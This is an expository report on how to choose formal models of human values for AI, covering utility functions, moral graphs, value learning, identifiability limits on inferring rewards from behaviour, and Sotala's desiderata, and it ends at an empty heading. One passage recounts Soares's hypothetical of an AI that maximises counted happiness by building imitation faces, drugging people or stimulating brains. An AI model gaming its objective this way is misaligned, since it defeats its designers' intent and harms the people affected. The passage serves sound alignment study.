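# Criteria for choosing formal models of human values for AI systems

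## What a formal model of values is and what a selection criterion does

A formal model of values is a mathematical or logical structure that is meant to represent what a person or group values precisely enough for a machine to compute with. "Be kind to your neighbours" expresses a value but is not a formal model, because it doesn't specify who counts as a neighbour or what to do when kindness to one harms another. An AI system that acts for people needs some representation of what they care about. Researchers in AI safety and machine ethics have proposed many, but they do not agree. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, reviews the work of 22 authors up to the beginning of 2019. Some of the theories it covers reduce human values to two drives, survival and reproduction, while others describe values as a huge web of associations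 between concepts and rewards. Some place values inside the brain, hidden from view, while others hold that values exist only in behaviour such as choosing and approving.

Someone who builds an AI system has to choose among formal models of human values, which this report calls candidate models. A selection criterion is a property that gives a reason to reject, rank or prefer candidate models. For example, a criterion might be that a model fits what psychologists know about people, or that people who disagree about morality could all accept it.

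### The main kinds of candidate

A small case helps to compare them. Ana has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, but on Friday her employer offers her a well-paid shift for the same day. A model's verdict is whatever follows from the model about this case, for example that Ana should keep her promise. A justification is a set of premises in the model that together support a verdict. "Ana promised" and "people should keep their promises" would form one.

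The most familiar candidate is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. If helping the neighbour on Saturday gets 10 and working the shift for extra pay gets 7, helping is the better choice. If the pay rose enough, the shift's number would pass 10. A reward function assigns numbers to situations or actions, and the modeller treats the agent as maximising their sum over time. The shift might bring Ana 6 on Saturday and −2 on each of the next four days, while the neighbour sulks, for a total of −2. Helping brings −1 for a sore back and then 1 on each of the four days, for a total of 3. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* treats utility functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents, and as a central tool in most machine learning. The equivalence is loose, because an ordering shows which outcome is better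 but not by how much.

With a ranked list of rules, by contrast, the highest-ranked rule that distinguishes between the options determines the choice. Suppose Ana's rules are, in order, to endanger nobody, to keep promises and to earn more. Neither of her options endangers anyone, so she chooses the one that keeps her promise, regardless of how much each pays.

A taxonomy sorts values into named categories and describes how the categories relate. The best known in this field comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His categories include benevolence, power, security and self-direction, and he treats the last two as opposed. Helping the neighbour falls under benevolence, and the extra pay falls under power, which includes wealth in Schwartz's scheme. These categories name the values involved in Ana's choice but don't determine which option fits her values better. To determine that, a modeller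 has to add how strongly Ana holds each value, which turns the taxonomy into something close to a utility function.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a graph of values called a moral graph. Each node is a card that describes one value, and each link runs from one value to another that participants judged wiser in a particular context. For example, a link might run from "taking good opportunities" to "being someone others can rely on" when a friend is counting on you, but in the opposite direction when your rent is overdue.

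Last, a set of agreed norms represents a group's values through the rules its members accept for dealing with one another. Ana's neighbours might agree that anyone who breaks a promise must find a substitute, which would let her take the shift if she sends her cousin. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) shows how to compute how well a norm serves a value. It models decisions as a Markov decision process, a standard formalism in which actions move the world from one state to another, and measures how the norm changes preferences over those moves. In a toy version with invented numbers, each move from "promise made" to "neighbour gets help" scores 1, and each move to "neighbour left alone" scores −1. If six promises in ten end well without the norm, the average score is 0.2. If nine in ten end well with it, the average is 0.8, so the norm raises the score for reliability by 0.6.

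Most of these candidates can give the same answer about Ana's Saturday, so getting this case right is no reason to prefer one of them. Watching what Ana does would not be enough either, because different models can fit the same behaviour. This is called a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one model.

### The value learning problem

Filling in any of these structures by hand is harder than it looks from the toy numbers. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes a patient's cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

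Patching the goal does not help much. Soares discussed an early proposal for a machine that would produce as many positive human emotions as possible, recognising them from faces, voices and body language. The easiest way to get a high count is to manufacture many small animatronic figures that imitate happiness. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain. Each patch blocks one method, but the machine still maximises the same count. Soares also drew on the thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a failure along a single dimension, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all value. He concluded that, on this assumption, specifying values correctly by hand is difficult if not impossible.

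The alternative is value learning, which means designing an AI system to infer what people value from evidence such as behaviour, speech or feedback. Soares compared it with recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a good rule for what a cat looks like, but people can train a recogniser on labelled examples. He described the value learning problem as how to build a machine to "reliably learn what to value and to act as its operators intended". Images are already grids of numbers, but a value learner of this kind has to sort outcomes, and Soares asked what an outcome is and what format a data set of outcomes would come in. Choosing a formal model of values includes choosing how to define and represent outcomes.

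Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already proposed a learner that does not commit itself to one utility function. It keeps a pool of possible ones, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. In simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is

V(*a*) = P(U₁) × E[U₁ | *a*] + P(U₂) × E[U₂ | *a*] + …

where P(U₁) is the probability that U₁ is the right utility function, and E[U₁ | *a*] is the utility that U₁ leads one to expect from the action.

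Suppose the pool for Ana holds two functions. U₁ weights reliability heavily and assigns 10 to helping and 0 to the shift. U₂ weights income heavily and assigns 2 to helping and 9 to the shift. If U₁ has a probability of 0.6, helping has an expected score of 6.8 and the shift 3.6. If U₁ has a probability of 0.3, helping scores 4.4 and the shift 6.3. The recommendation switches from helping to the shift when the probability of U₁ falls below about 0.41, so it depends on how that probability is assigned.

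Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a 2015 blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, that Dewey's proposal contains no standard by which people or the AI could judge whether a utility function is correct. Suppose Ana has broken three of her last ten promises for the sake of paid work. Those three days may be evidence for U₂, or they may be lapses that she regrets, in which case they are no evidence against U₁. The formula does not determine which reading is right, because it takes as given the probability that each utility function is correct, and that probability is meaningless until someone explains what "correct" means.

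Sotala knew of one attempt to explain it, a 2015 paper by Can Eren Sezener. Sezener identified a person's values with the program that generates the person's rewards, and gave an equation for the probability that any given program is the true one. The equation is incomputable, though approximations might be possible. The equation gives "correct" a meaning only for someone who already accepts that a person's values are a reward function. Sotala instead listed eight properties that any definition of human values should have, including psychological realism.

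### Three questions behind the word "values"

A model may describe what people actually value, what they ought to value, or what an AI system should be built to follow, and a model that is correct for one of these purposes may be wrong for another. Suppose Ana enjoys it when a rival at work fails. A model of what she actually values is wrong if it omits this enjoyment, but a model of what she ought to value is probably wrong if it includes it. The designers of a calendar assistant for Ana might sensibly use neither model and have the assistant follow her instructions within some limits. The values, rules, preferences or whatever else an AI system is trained or built to conform to are usually called its alignment target.

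Writers on alignment often mix questions of design, ethics and fact, sometimes within a sentence. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, lists intentions, preferences, instructions and values as rival goals and chooses values. It defines alignment with values as AI systems doing what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. This definition combines a design question (what AI systems should do), an ethical question (what people morally ought to do) and a factual question that a survey could answer (how a society defines what people ought to do). If a society defines this badly, the survey's answer will differ from the ethical one, and the definition doesn't specify which one designers should follow.

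Loose terminology is common in research on value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers from a search that ran to November 2023, and analysed 85 of them in full. They found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what AI should align with. Some papers defined value alignment as the coordination of objective functions, others as a fit between norms and values, and some didn't define it. Most took their account of values from Schwartz, which McKinlay and colleagues attribute to its empirical support and a structure that suits machine implementation. Only one person coded the papers, so someone else might have classified some of them differently. The screening favoured papers that tried to define value alignment, so definitions are probably even looser in the wider literature.

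McKinlay and colleagues suggest distinguishing between values, goals and preferences. Values are the most general and abstract, goals are what values lead to in a particular context, and preferences are priorities among options. For example, loyalty is one of Ana's values, getting the neighbour's boxes across town by Saturday evening is a goal, and helping rather than working is a preference.

A criterion that suits one question can mislead on another. Psychological realism, or agreement with what psychologists know about how people value and choose, is a natural requirement for a description of what people actually value. If designers required it of a model of what people ought to value, they would have to include every prejudice that psychologists have measured. Coherence with considered moral judgements is a better test of that kind of model. The goal of this test is what philosophers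 call reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. When one AI system will affect millions of people, it also matters whether those who disagree could accept its alignment target, though this hardly matters for a description of Ana alone.

Other criteria concern a model's structure. Expressive range is the range of kinds of value the model can represent. A model has overlapping justifications if it contains several justifications for the same verdict. Derivability is how easily someone could reconstruct one value from the others, and a basis is a smallest set of values from which a model can derive the rest. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people can infer values from other values, and that the habit of representing values with simple utility functions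 has obscured this. It is less obvious which of the three questions these structural criteria help to answer.

### Filters, scores and tie-breakers

In a discussion under the forum post *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), one commenter sketched a formalism in which a perfect agent always takes the action a human most prefers, and may learn what that is by asking or watching the human. A second commenter replied that the two methods will sometimes give different answers. The second commenter also complained that nobody has even a reasonable set of criteria for judging whether a proposed formalism is fit for use, and doubted that an adequate list is possible. The first replied that a formalism that saves more lives is better than one that saves fewer, and that this is enough to start from.

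That answer is itself a criterion, and it assumes that lives saved are the right measure, which is part of what a model of values is supposed to settle. The complaint is also overstated as a description of the literature, since Sotala had published a list six years before the post. It is a stronger objection to how such lists are used, because a list of good properties doesn't settle what to do with a model that has five of them and lacks three.

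A criterion can be used as a filter, a score or a tie-breaker. A filter rejects every model that falls below a threshold, a score ranks models by how well they do, and a tie-breaker decides only between models that are equal on everything else that counts. How a criterion is used can matter as much as which criterion is chosen. In an invented example with three models, model A predicts 92% of a person's choices and rates 2 out of 10 for how easily people can read and check it. Model B predicts 88% and rates 9, and model C predicts 60% and rates 10.

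| Job of predictive accuracy | Job of readability | Model chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Tie-breaker | A |
| Filter, at 85% | Score | B |
| Tie-breaker | Score | C |

With the same two criteria and the same facts, any of the three can win.

A criterion used as a filter may rule out every model, and many of the relevant properties come in degrees, so someone has to justify where the threshold is set. If several criteria are used to score models, the scores need weights before anyone can add them up, and the weights are value judgements too. A criterion used only to break ties may never be needed.

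Authors rarely say which job they intend their criteria to do, but it can be inferred from how they use them. Sotala found that Sezener's model fell short on most of the eight properties on his own list and still called it a step forward, which makes sense only if the list is a kind of score. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* presents six criteria that an alignment target must meet, which describes a filter. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on defining the behaviour people want from an AI system, uses efficiency as something close to a tie-breaker. For the purpose of definition, it allows schemes that would need infinite computing power, but it prefers definitions that look as if they could run efficiently.

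### Judging the model and judging the procedure

The six criteria for the moral graph also differ in what they apply to. Three apply to the finished graph, which should be fine-grained enough to guide behaviour, generalise to new situations, and be something people can explore and interpret. Two apply to the procedure that produces the graph. It should be robust, so that a rich outsider would find it hard to sway the result, and scalable, so that adding participants yields wiser values. The sixth, legitimacy, requires that the people affected recognise and endorse the values in use. It depends on those people as much as on the graph, and a fair procedure may help win their endorsement.

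Two towns could end up with identical graphs, one from an open survey and the other from a survey that a company had flooded with fake participants. The residents of the second town would have good reason to reject theirs, even though nothing in the graph itself would reveal the problem. Even a faultless procedure can produce a graph that gives little guidance, because the cards from an honest survey might all amount to "be good". The choice between honest procedures is not neutral either, because, as McKinlay and colleagues point out, different ways of combining people's values are likely to favour different people.

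## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot choose a model

Simplicity doesn't settle the choice between models of a person's values that fit the same behaviour, although scientists would normally prefer the simplest model. This is true even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the person they observed behaved optimally, and worked out which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. A great many would. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of a reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal.

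Ng and Russell's test of whether an observed action is optimal, compared with one alternative, is

(P₁ − P₂)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P₁ and P₂ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative, respectively. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, including future rewards. Multiplying it by P₁ − P₂ shows whether the observed action leads somewhere at least as good as the alternative does.

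Suppose Ana helps her neighbour move instead of working. Helping leaves her permanently in a state with a grateful neighbour, while working would have left her permanently in one with more money. The test only requires the first state's reward to be at least as high as the second's. Rewards of 10 and 7 pass, as do 1 and −500, or 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell suggested heuristics for narrowing the set of possible reward functions. One picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of rewards. Another penalises large rewards, so that most states get zero. With a limit of 10, the first heuristic gives Ana 10 for gratitude and −10 for money, which implies that she strongly dislikes being paid. Adding a light penalty doesn't change this result, and a heavy one leads back to zero reward everywhere. The heuristics select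 a reward function, but nothing in Ana's behaviour supports that choice.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) distinguishes two familiar kinds of ambiguity from a worse one. The first is harmless, because doubling all of Ana's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change her order of preference. The second disappears if an observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. The worse kind arises when the agent is not optimal, and watching the agent in more environments may not remove it.

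### Planners and rewards

People are not optimal. Ana might take the shift because she is tired and the money is in front of her. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, therefore treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a way of behaving and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and slips. In symbols,

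p(R) = π

where the policy π specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce exactly the policy that the person follows.

The next premise is that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. More observation would not help, because the observer can already predict every action.

These premises imply that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward function, as three compatible pairs show for Ana's Saturday.

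| Planner | Reward for helping | Reward for working | What Ana does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the best option | 1 | −1 | Helps |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | 1 | Helps |
| Indifferent: helps whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Helps |

All three pairs make the same predictions, but an assistant would treat Ana very differently depending on which one it acted on. With the first pair, it would protect her Saturdays with the neighbour. With the second, it would try to stop her from going, and with the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

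The possible regret, meaning the gap between the best result available and the result achieved, is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. If the assistant doesn't know whether helping is worth 1 and working −1 or the reverse, committing to either option risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1, and no policy guarantees a lower expected regret.

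Armstrong and Mindermann read the result as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. Here the missing premise is about the planner.

### Why the simplest pair is not the right one

Results of this kind tend to assume that the observer has no prior expectations, and they usually stop holding if the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this preference does not solve the problem here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description.

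Suppose the shortest program for Ana's whole policy is 10,000 bits long (all the lengths here are invented). Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so takes only a few bits, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. A planner that contains the policy and an instruction to ignore rewards, paired with a reward function of zero, is a very silly model of Ana, but it might take only 10,050 bits.

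Another silly pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a talk on the result, Armstrong described the corresponding theory as "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

A plausible pair has to contain both the policy and the facts about where Ana falls short of her own values. If that takes 12,000 bits, and each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the indifferent pair's prior probability is 2 to the power of 1,950 times higher. Reversing both the planner and the rewards in the plausible pair takes very few bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes what Ana wants from the exact opposite.

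Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly pairs and the reversed pairs are simple in any reasonable programming language. The language must be reasonable because someone could design one in which the single symbol "0" stands for the plausible pair. They only conjecture that plausible pairs are longer. Their evidence is that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A plausible pair would have to specify the size of that effect for each kind of goods. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so the policy alone is unlikely to contain the answer.

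The conjecture matters because if the plausible pair were in fact the shortest that produces Ana's policy, at 10,020 bits, its 30-bit lead over the indifferent pair would favour it by odds of about a billion to one. But another equally reasonable programming language could change the lengths by 30 bits or more and reverse the order, so the modeller's choice of language would determine which values they attribute to Ana.

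Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair near the minimum. One commenter on the result objected that only the reward function matters, so it might be enough to find a simple one and let the planner be complicated, but the simplest reward function is zero everywhere. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out the three standard silly pairs but allows mixtures of them.

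Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a plainer version of the argument. In introducing it, the AI researcher Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method that machine learning uses to favour simple models. He still took the proof as suggesting that those methods would fail too.

Choosing the wrong pair matters more for an AI system than it does in physics, where the same trick works. A theorist could put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and pair them with a trivial law. Nobody gives up on physics for that reason, which might mean that the argument proves too much. But an odd division between laws and starting conditions does little harm if the predictions are right, whereas an AI system would take the reward function out of its pair and pursue it in situations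 that Ana has never faced.

### Speech, brains and language models

Speech alone does not escape the theorem, because speech is also behaviour. Ana's policy already includes her saying "I wish I had kept my promise", along with everything she would say in any interview. An anti-rational planner with reversed rewards produces the same sentence. Her words become evidence about her values once the modeller adds a sensible assumption, for example that calm people with no reason to lie usually report what they want.

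Stated reasons can reveal more than a choice does, such as whether Ana took the shift for the money or to avoid the neighbour. But they are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A modeller who relies on what people say also has to decide which of their statements to count.

Brain data is a harder case, because the same behaviour can come from different processes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house of kings and tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. Bob is unlikely to have that pair, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he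 will win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both lead her to call.

Alice's internal algorithm could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But to read the algorithm this way, an observer has to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. The states of a human brain have no labels, so the observer also needs a theory of what they mean.

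Knowing an agent's full algorithm may not settle what it values. Armstrong's post describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button. Pressing the switch again sends it back to the first. The same program fits three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from a constraint. Or it may simply enjoy whichever button it is pressing at the time.

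One commenter replied that biology could decide, since a switch that lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness has damaged the agent. This works only if one assumes that evolution's goals are the agent's own, which Armstrong and Mindermann reject for humans. In a later discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not without a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that a post on the question was coming.

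The knowledge in a large language model is more promising. Novels, advice columns and court reports contain many judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, and a model trained on such text can reproduce many of them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and irrationality. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and that no one learned these assumptions from observation. A language model could supply many of them without anyone writing them down.

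That would solve much of the practical problem, though the theorem still holds. Designers who rely on a language model in this way assume that the judgements it has learned are good, and those judgements differ between cultures. A model's success at its tasks does not confirm this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models with people's ratings, notes that practitioners study such methods by measuring performance on particular skills rather than how well models match particular values.

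### How far modest assumptions go

The best reply to the theorem is that nobody has to infer values without any prior assumptions. In a comment on Armstrong's post, one reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. The anti-rational pair implies that he wanted to stab himself, and the zero reward function implies that he didn't care, so this one case seems enough to reject both. He argued that a large data set of such cases would eliminate most of the dangerous reward functions, and that the need for assumptions is not a strong argument against inferring rewards from behaviour.

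Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out a lot, but denied that they are enough to reach a safe or reasonable reward function. Any particular reward function is easy to reject, he argued, but an enormous number remain. In his view, anyone who keeps adding examples until only the right one is left has in effect written it by hand. The reader wasn't persuaded, and neither of them had a worked-out set of constraints to test. Another commenter proposed requiring that people be much better than chance at getting what the reward function rewards, then noticed that this tends to pick out simple means to an end instead of the end itself.

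Researchers often assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(value / noise level). At a noise level of 1, Ana's record of three broken promises in ten implies that keeping a promise is worth about 0.85 more to her than the money. At a noise level of 2, it implies about 1.7. If the three lapses were all mistakes that she regrets, both figures are probably too low. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that such repeated errors distort the inference.

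Later researchers have studied how much ambiguity remains after a modeller makes such an assumption. The reward function is usually called partially identifiable when the evidence narrows it down to a group of candidates but not to a single one. Researchers have often responded by adding constraints until only one reward function fits. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead describe the group that remains under given assumptions. They do this for several kinds of evidence, including people's preferences between whole courses of events.

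*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an exact definition of ambiguity in the data. Let R* be the true reward function and f the process that turns a reward function into data, so that the learner observes f(R*). The learner can end up with any reward function R for which f(R) = f(R*). The ambiguity of the data is the way f sorts all reward functions into groups that produce identical data. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group containing R* is good enough for the purpose at hand. For choosing actions, they must all recommend the same actions as R*.

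Suppose the data show only that Ana prefers helping to working, and working to an idle Saturday. Rewards of 10, 7 and 0 fit, and so do 10, 2 and 0. Helping has the highest reward in both sets, so the assistant doesn't need to know which is right to choose for this Saturday. Then the neighbour says there is an even chance that the move will be cancelled, which would leave Ana idle if she had turned down the shift. Keeping Saturday free now has an expected reward of 5. That is less than the shift's 7 in the first set but more than its 2 in the second, so the better choice now depends on which set is right. Data on how Ana chooses under risk could settle this. Skalse and colleagues likewise note that different sources of data may carry complementary information, and that combining them can remove some of the ambiguity.

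*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents who do not discount the future at a constant rate. Many people behave this way. For example, someone might take £10 today over £11 tomorrow, but prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30. All of this work helps a designer who commits to a particular f, which contains the planner. If f is also unknown and unrestricted, the group grows to include every reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

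### Aiming for an adequate model

Armstrong responds to the theorem by openly adding the missing premises. He and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone cannot establish. Armstrong also gave up the search for a uniquely correct model. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he complains that people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some, he says, end up with a complete theory that ignores most of what people care about, such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Others analyse a tiny part of the problem thoroughly, as in the many papers on the trolley problem.

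He aims for an adequate model instead, and sets two conditions. The model must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. Any value the person holds strongly must also strongly influence the final reward function, unless the person's other values strongly conflict with it. The second condition also covers values about values, such as wanting to care less about money.

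Armstrong's method gives each value a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and multiplies this by how far the value endorses each possible reward. His example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that liking bacon has a weight of 0.6 and slimness 0.5, so bacon outweighs slimness. The person also believes, with a weight of 0.6, that short-term pleasures should count for less, and this belief endorses the liking for bacon at −0.5. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.3. Because values can refer to one another in circles, he puts them in every possible order, lets each value adjust only those after it, and averages the results. The belief comes before the liking for bacon in half of the orders, so the weight of bacon falls on average by 0.15, to 0.45, which is less than the weight of slimness.

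Some values are barely formed. Someone who has never thought about liposuction might come to oppose it after reading that lazy people use it to cheat, or to favour it after reading that efficient people use it to optimise. Armstrong proposes that the AI system estimate how the person's view would develop across many possible futures, excluding those in which the system had steered the person. He admits that he has no exact definition of the excluded futures and calls this a critical problem.

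Armstrong's 2019 research agenda develops the approach, starting from small comparisons in a person's own mental models, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. It brings these out with short hypothetical questions that don't disturb the person much. Treating the comparisons as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption. The approach avoids the theorem because it relies on what happens inside the person as well as on behaviour. The agenda then combines the comparisons into a single utility function. Armstrong doesn't think that human preferences have this form, but he expects a utility function to stay more stable than the alternatives when a system modifies itself.

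Preferences about preferences play a large part in the agenda. They raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, though a weak wish to meet some formal standard of conduct need not override a deep love for a particular person. People may also have preferences about how their preferences are combined. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, since many philosophers regard simplicity as a virtue in a moral theory. Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem, as does the case of a person who rejects whatever a machine says their values are simply because a machine said it.

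The agenda is still far from a working system. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences. Working through the example suggested to Armstrong that there may be a cleaner way to combine these preferences. By 2022 he was working on what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compared this to the disappearance of the ether from physics.

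The first condition of adequacy looks circular, because it tests a model of someone's values against those same values. In practice, rough knowledge of the values is enough to reject some models, such as one that told Ana to avoid all human company because company sometimes hurts. But many different models would avoid mistakes that serious and give every strong value some influence, so adequacy alone can't choose among them. The agenda's starting point is also partly a claim about psychology. If people don't have the kind of mental models Armstrong describes, his method has nothing to combine, which is a reason to ask, as Sotala did, for a testable definition of values.

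## Psychological realism

Methods other than Armstrong's also depend on claims about psychology. Noisy rationality, for example, assumes that people's mistakes are random. If such an assumption is false, a learner can fit someone's behaviour closely and still attribute to them values they don't hold. Psychological realism is meant to catch this error. *Desiderata for a model of human values* defines a model as realistic if it is compatible with what researchers know about people's current values and makes no predictions about behaviour that evidence shows to be false. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) added that the model should at least correctly predict what most typical test subjects do.

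A test for young children shows how a model that infers preferences directly from choices can fail. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, although they understand that this gets them only two. The model would therefore assign these children a preference for two treats over five. Sotala thought it safe to presume that the children were not particularly happy with the result, though the researchers had not reported their reactions. A more realistic model would assign them a preference for five treats and a weak ability to stop themselves from pointing at what they want.

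### Sotala's eight properties

Realism was one of eight properties on Sotala's 2015 list. He limited the list to a single person's values because he thought researchers should understand those before trying to combine the values of many people. He considered usefulness for building safe AI the most important property, and arguably the source of all the others. A useful model lets an AI system check whether its picture of someone's values is correct, and lets engineers judge whether a proposed design would further those values.

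Realism, testability and integration with existing science ground a model in evidence. A testable model is specific enough to make clear predictions, and an integrated model fits established findings in fields such as moral psychology, neuroscience and behavioural economics. Realism must be combined with the other two, because a vague model can avoid false predictions by making none. For example, no experiment conflicts with the claim that "people pursue what matters to them", but the claim would be too vague to be useful to an engineer.

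Sotala also wanted a functional account of how values affect and drive behaviour, detailed enough for a programmer to simulate agents with similar values and see whether they behave as expected. A list of what Ana values, such as reliability, income and rest, does not explain how those values affect what she does. A model in which the thought of letting her neighbour down makes her uneasy, and the unease makes her less likely to take the shift, begins to explain this.

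The remaining properties concern things that a plain utility function handles badly. The model should represent inner conflicts, including desires about one's own desires, and how people resolve them. It should allow for values that change, and predict how they would change after particular events. An AI system with such a model could warn people about choices they favour now but would later regret. In 2016 Sotala gave another reason: a system with a fixed model might keep enforcing values that people no longer held. Finally, the model should extend existing values to situations that nobody has faced before.

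### The addict and the landowner

Sotala's example of inner conflict is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. It comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who contrasted this unwilling addict with a "wanton". According to a Pomona College course page, a wanton may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one wins. A utility function that assigns 8 to taking the drug and 5 to abstaining describes both people equally well, but an assistant that hid the drug would help the unwilling addict and merely frustrate the wanton.

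A utility function can represent the unwilling addict's wish to be rid of the craving, because an outcome may include a state of mind. The function could assign 9 to being free of the craving and 2 to taking the drug while wishing not to want it. Defenders of utility functions can fairly make this point, and one commenter on Sotala's list did accuse him of attacking a straw man. However, the function still doesn't explain why the addict takes the drug anyway, and Sotala had asked for a model of how people resolve such conflicts.

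Sotala's example of a new situation is the arrival of the aeroplane. American law had traditionally given landowners control of everything above their land. Aeroplanes raised the question of whether owners could forbid flights over their property. Congress declared the airways public, and the law came to limit ownership to some height above the ground. Sotala guessed that this seemed acceptable because it hardly weakened the position of landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A model that stores "ownership extends upwards without limit" as a preference, with no record of why anyone holds it, cannot produce that compromise.

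The example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Causby* (1946), which is more instructive than Sotala's retelling. The Court rejected the old doctrine because it would have exposed the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. But the Court also held that the government had taken something from the landowners and owed them compensation. The landowners ran a chicken farm near a North Carolina airport, and military aircraft approached the runway 83 feet above their land, 18 feet above the tallest tree. About 150 chickens died by flying into the walls in fright, and the owners gave up the business.

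The government argued that landowners have no claim to air they haven't occupied, with buildings or otherwise. A model that stored this rule would have permitted the flights, which passed 67 feet above the house. The Court reasoned from the purpose of ownership. Landowners need control of the air immediately above their land to put up buildings, plant trees or even run fences, so they own at least as much of it as they can use in connection with the land. A flight at 10,000 feet doesn't interfere with these uses, but regular flights at 83 feet ruined the farm. By the same reasoning, the Court concluded that a hypothetical elevated railway at that height would also take part of the property, even with no supports on the land.

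This is good evidence for Sotala's point that a model must contain the reasons behind a value to limit the value sensibly. One difficulty is that the model needs all the important reasons. For example, a silent drone with a camera would disturb no chickens but would bother an owner who values privacy. Another is that the Court also weighed the owners' interests against the public's, which a model of one person's values cannot do, and Sotala's list covers only such models.

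### Values as a reward function

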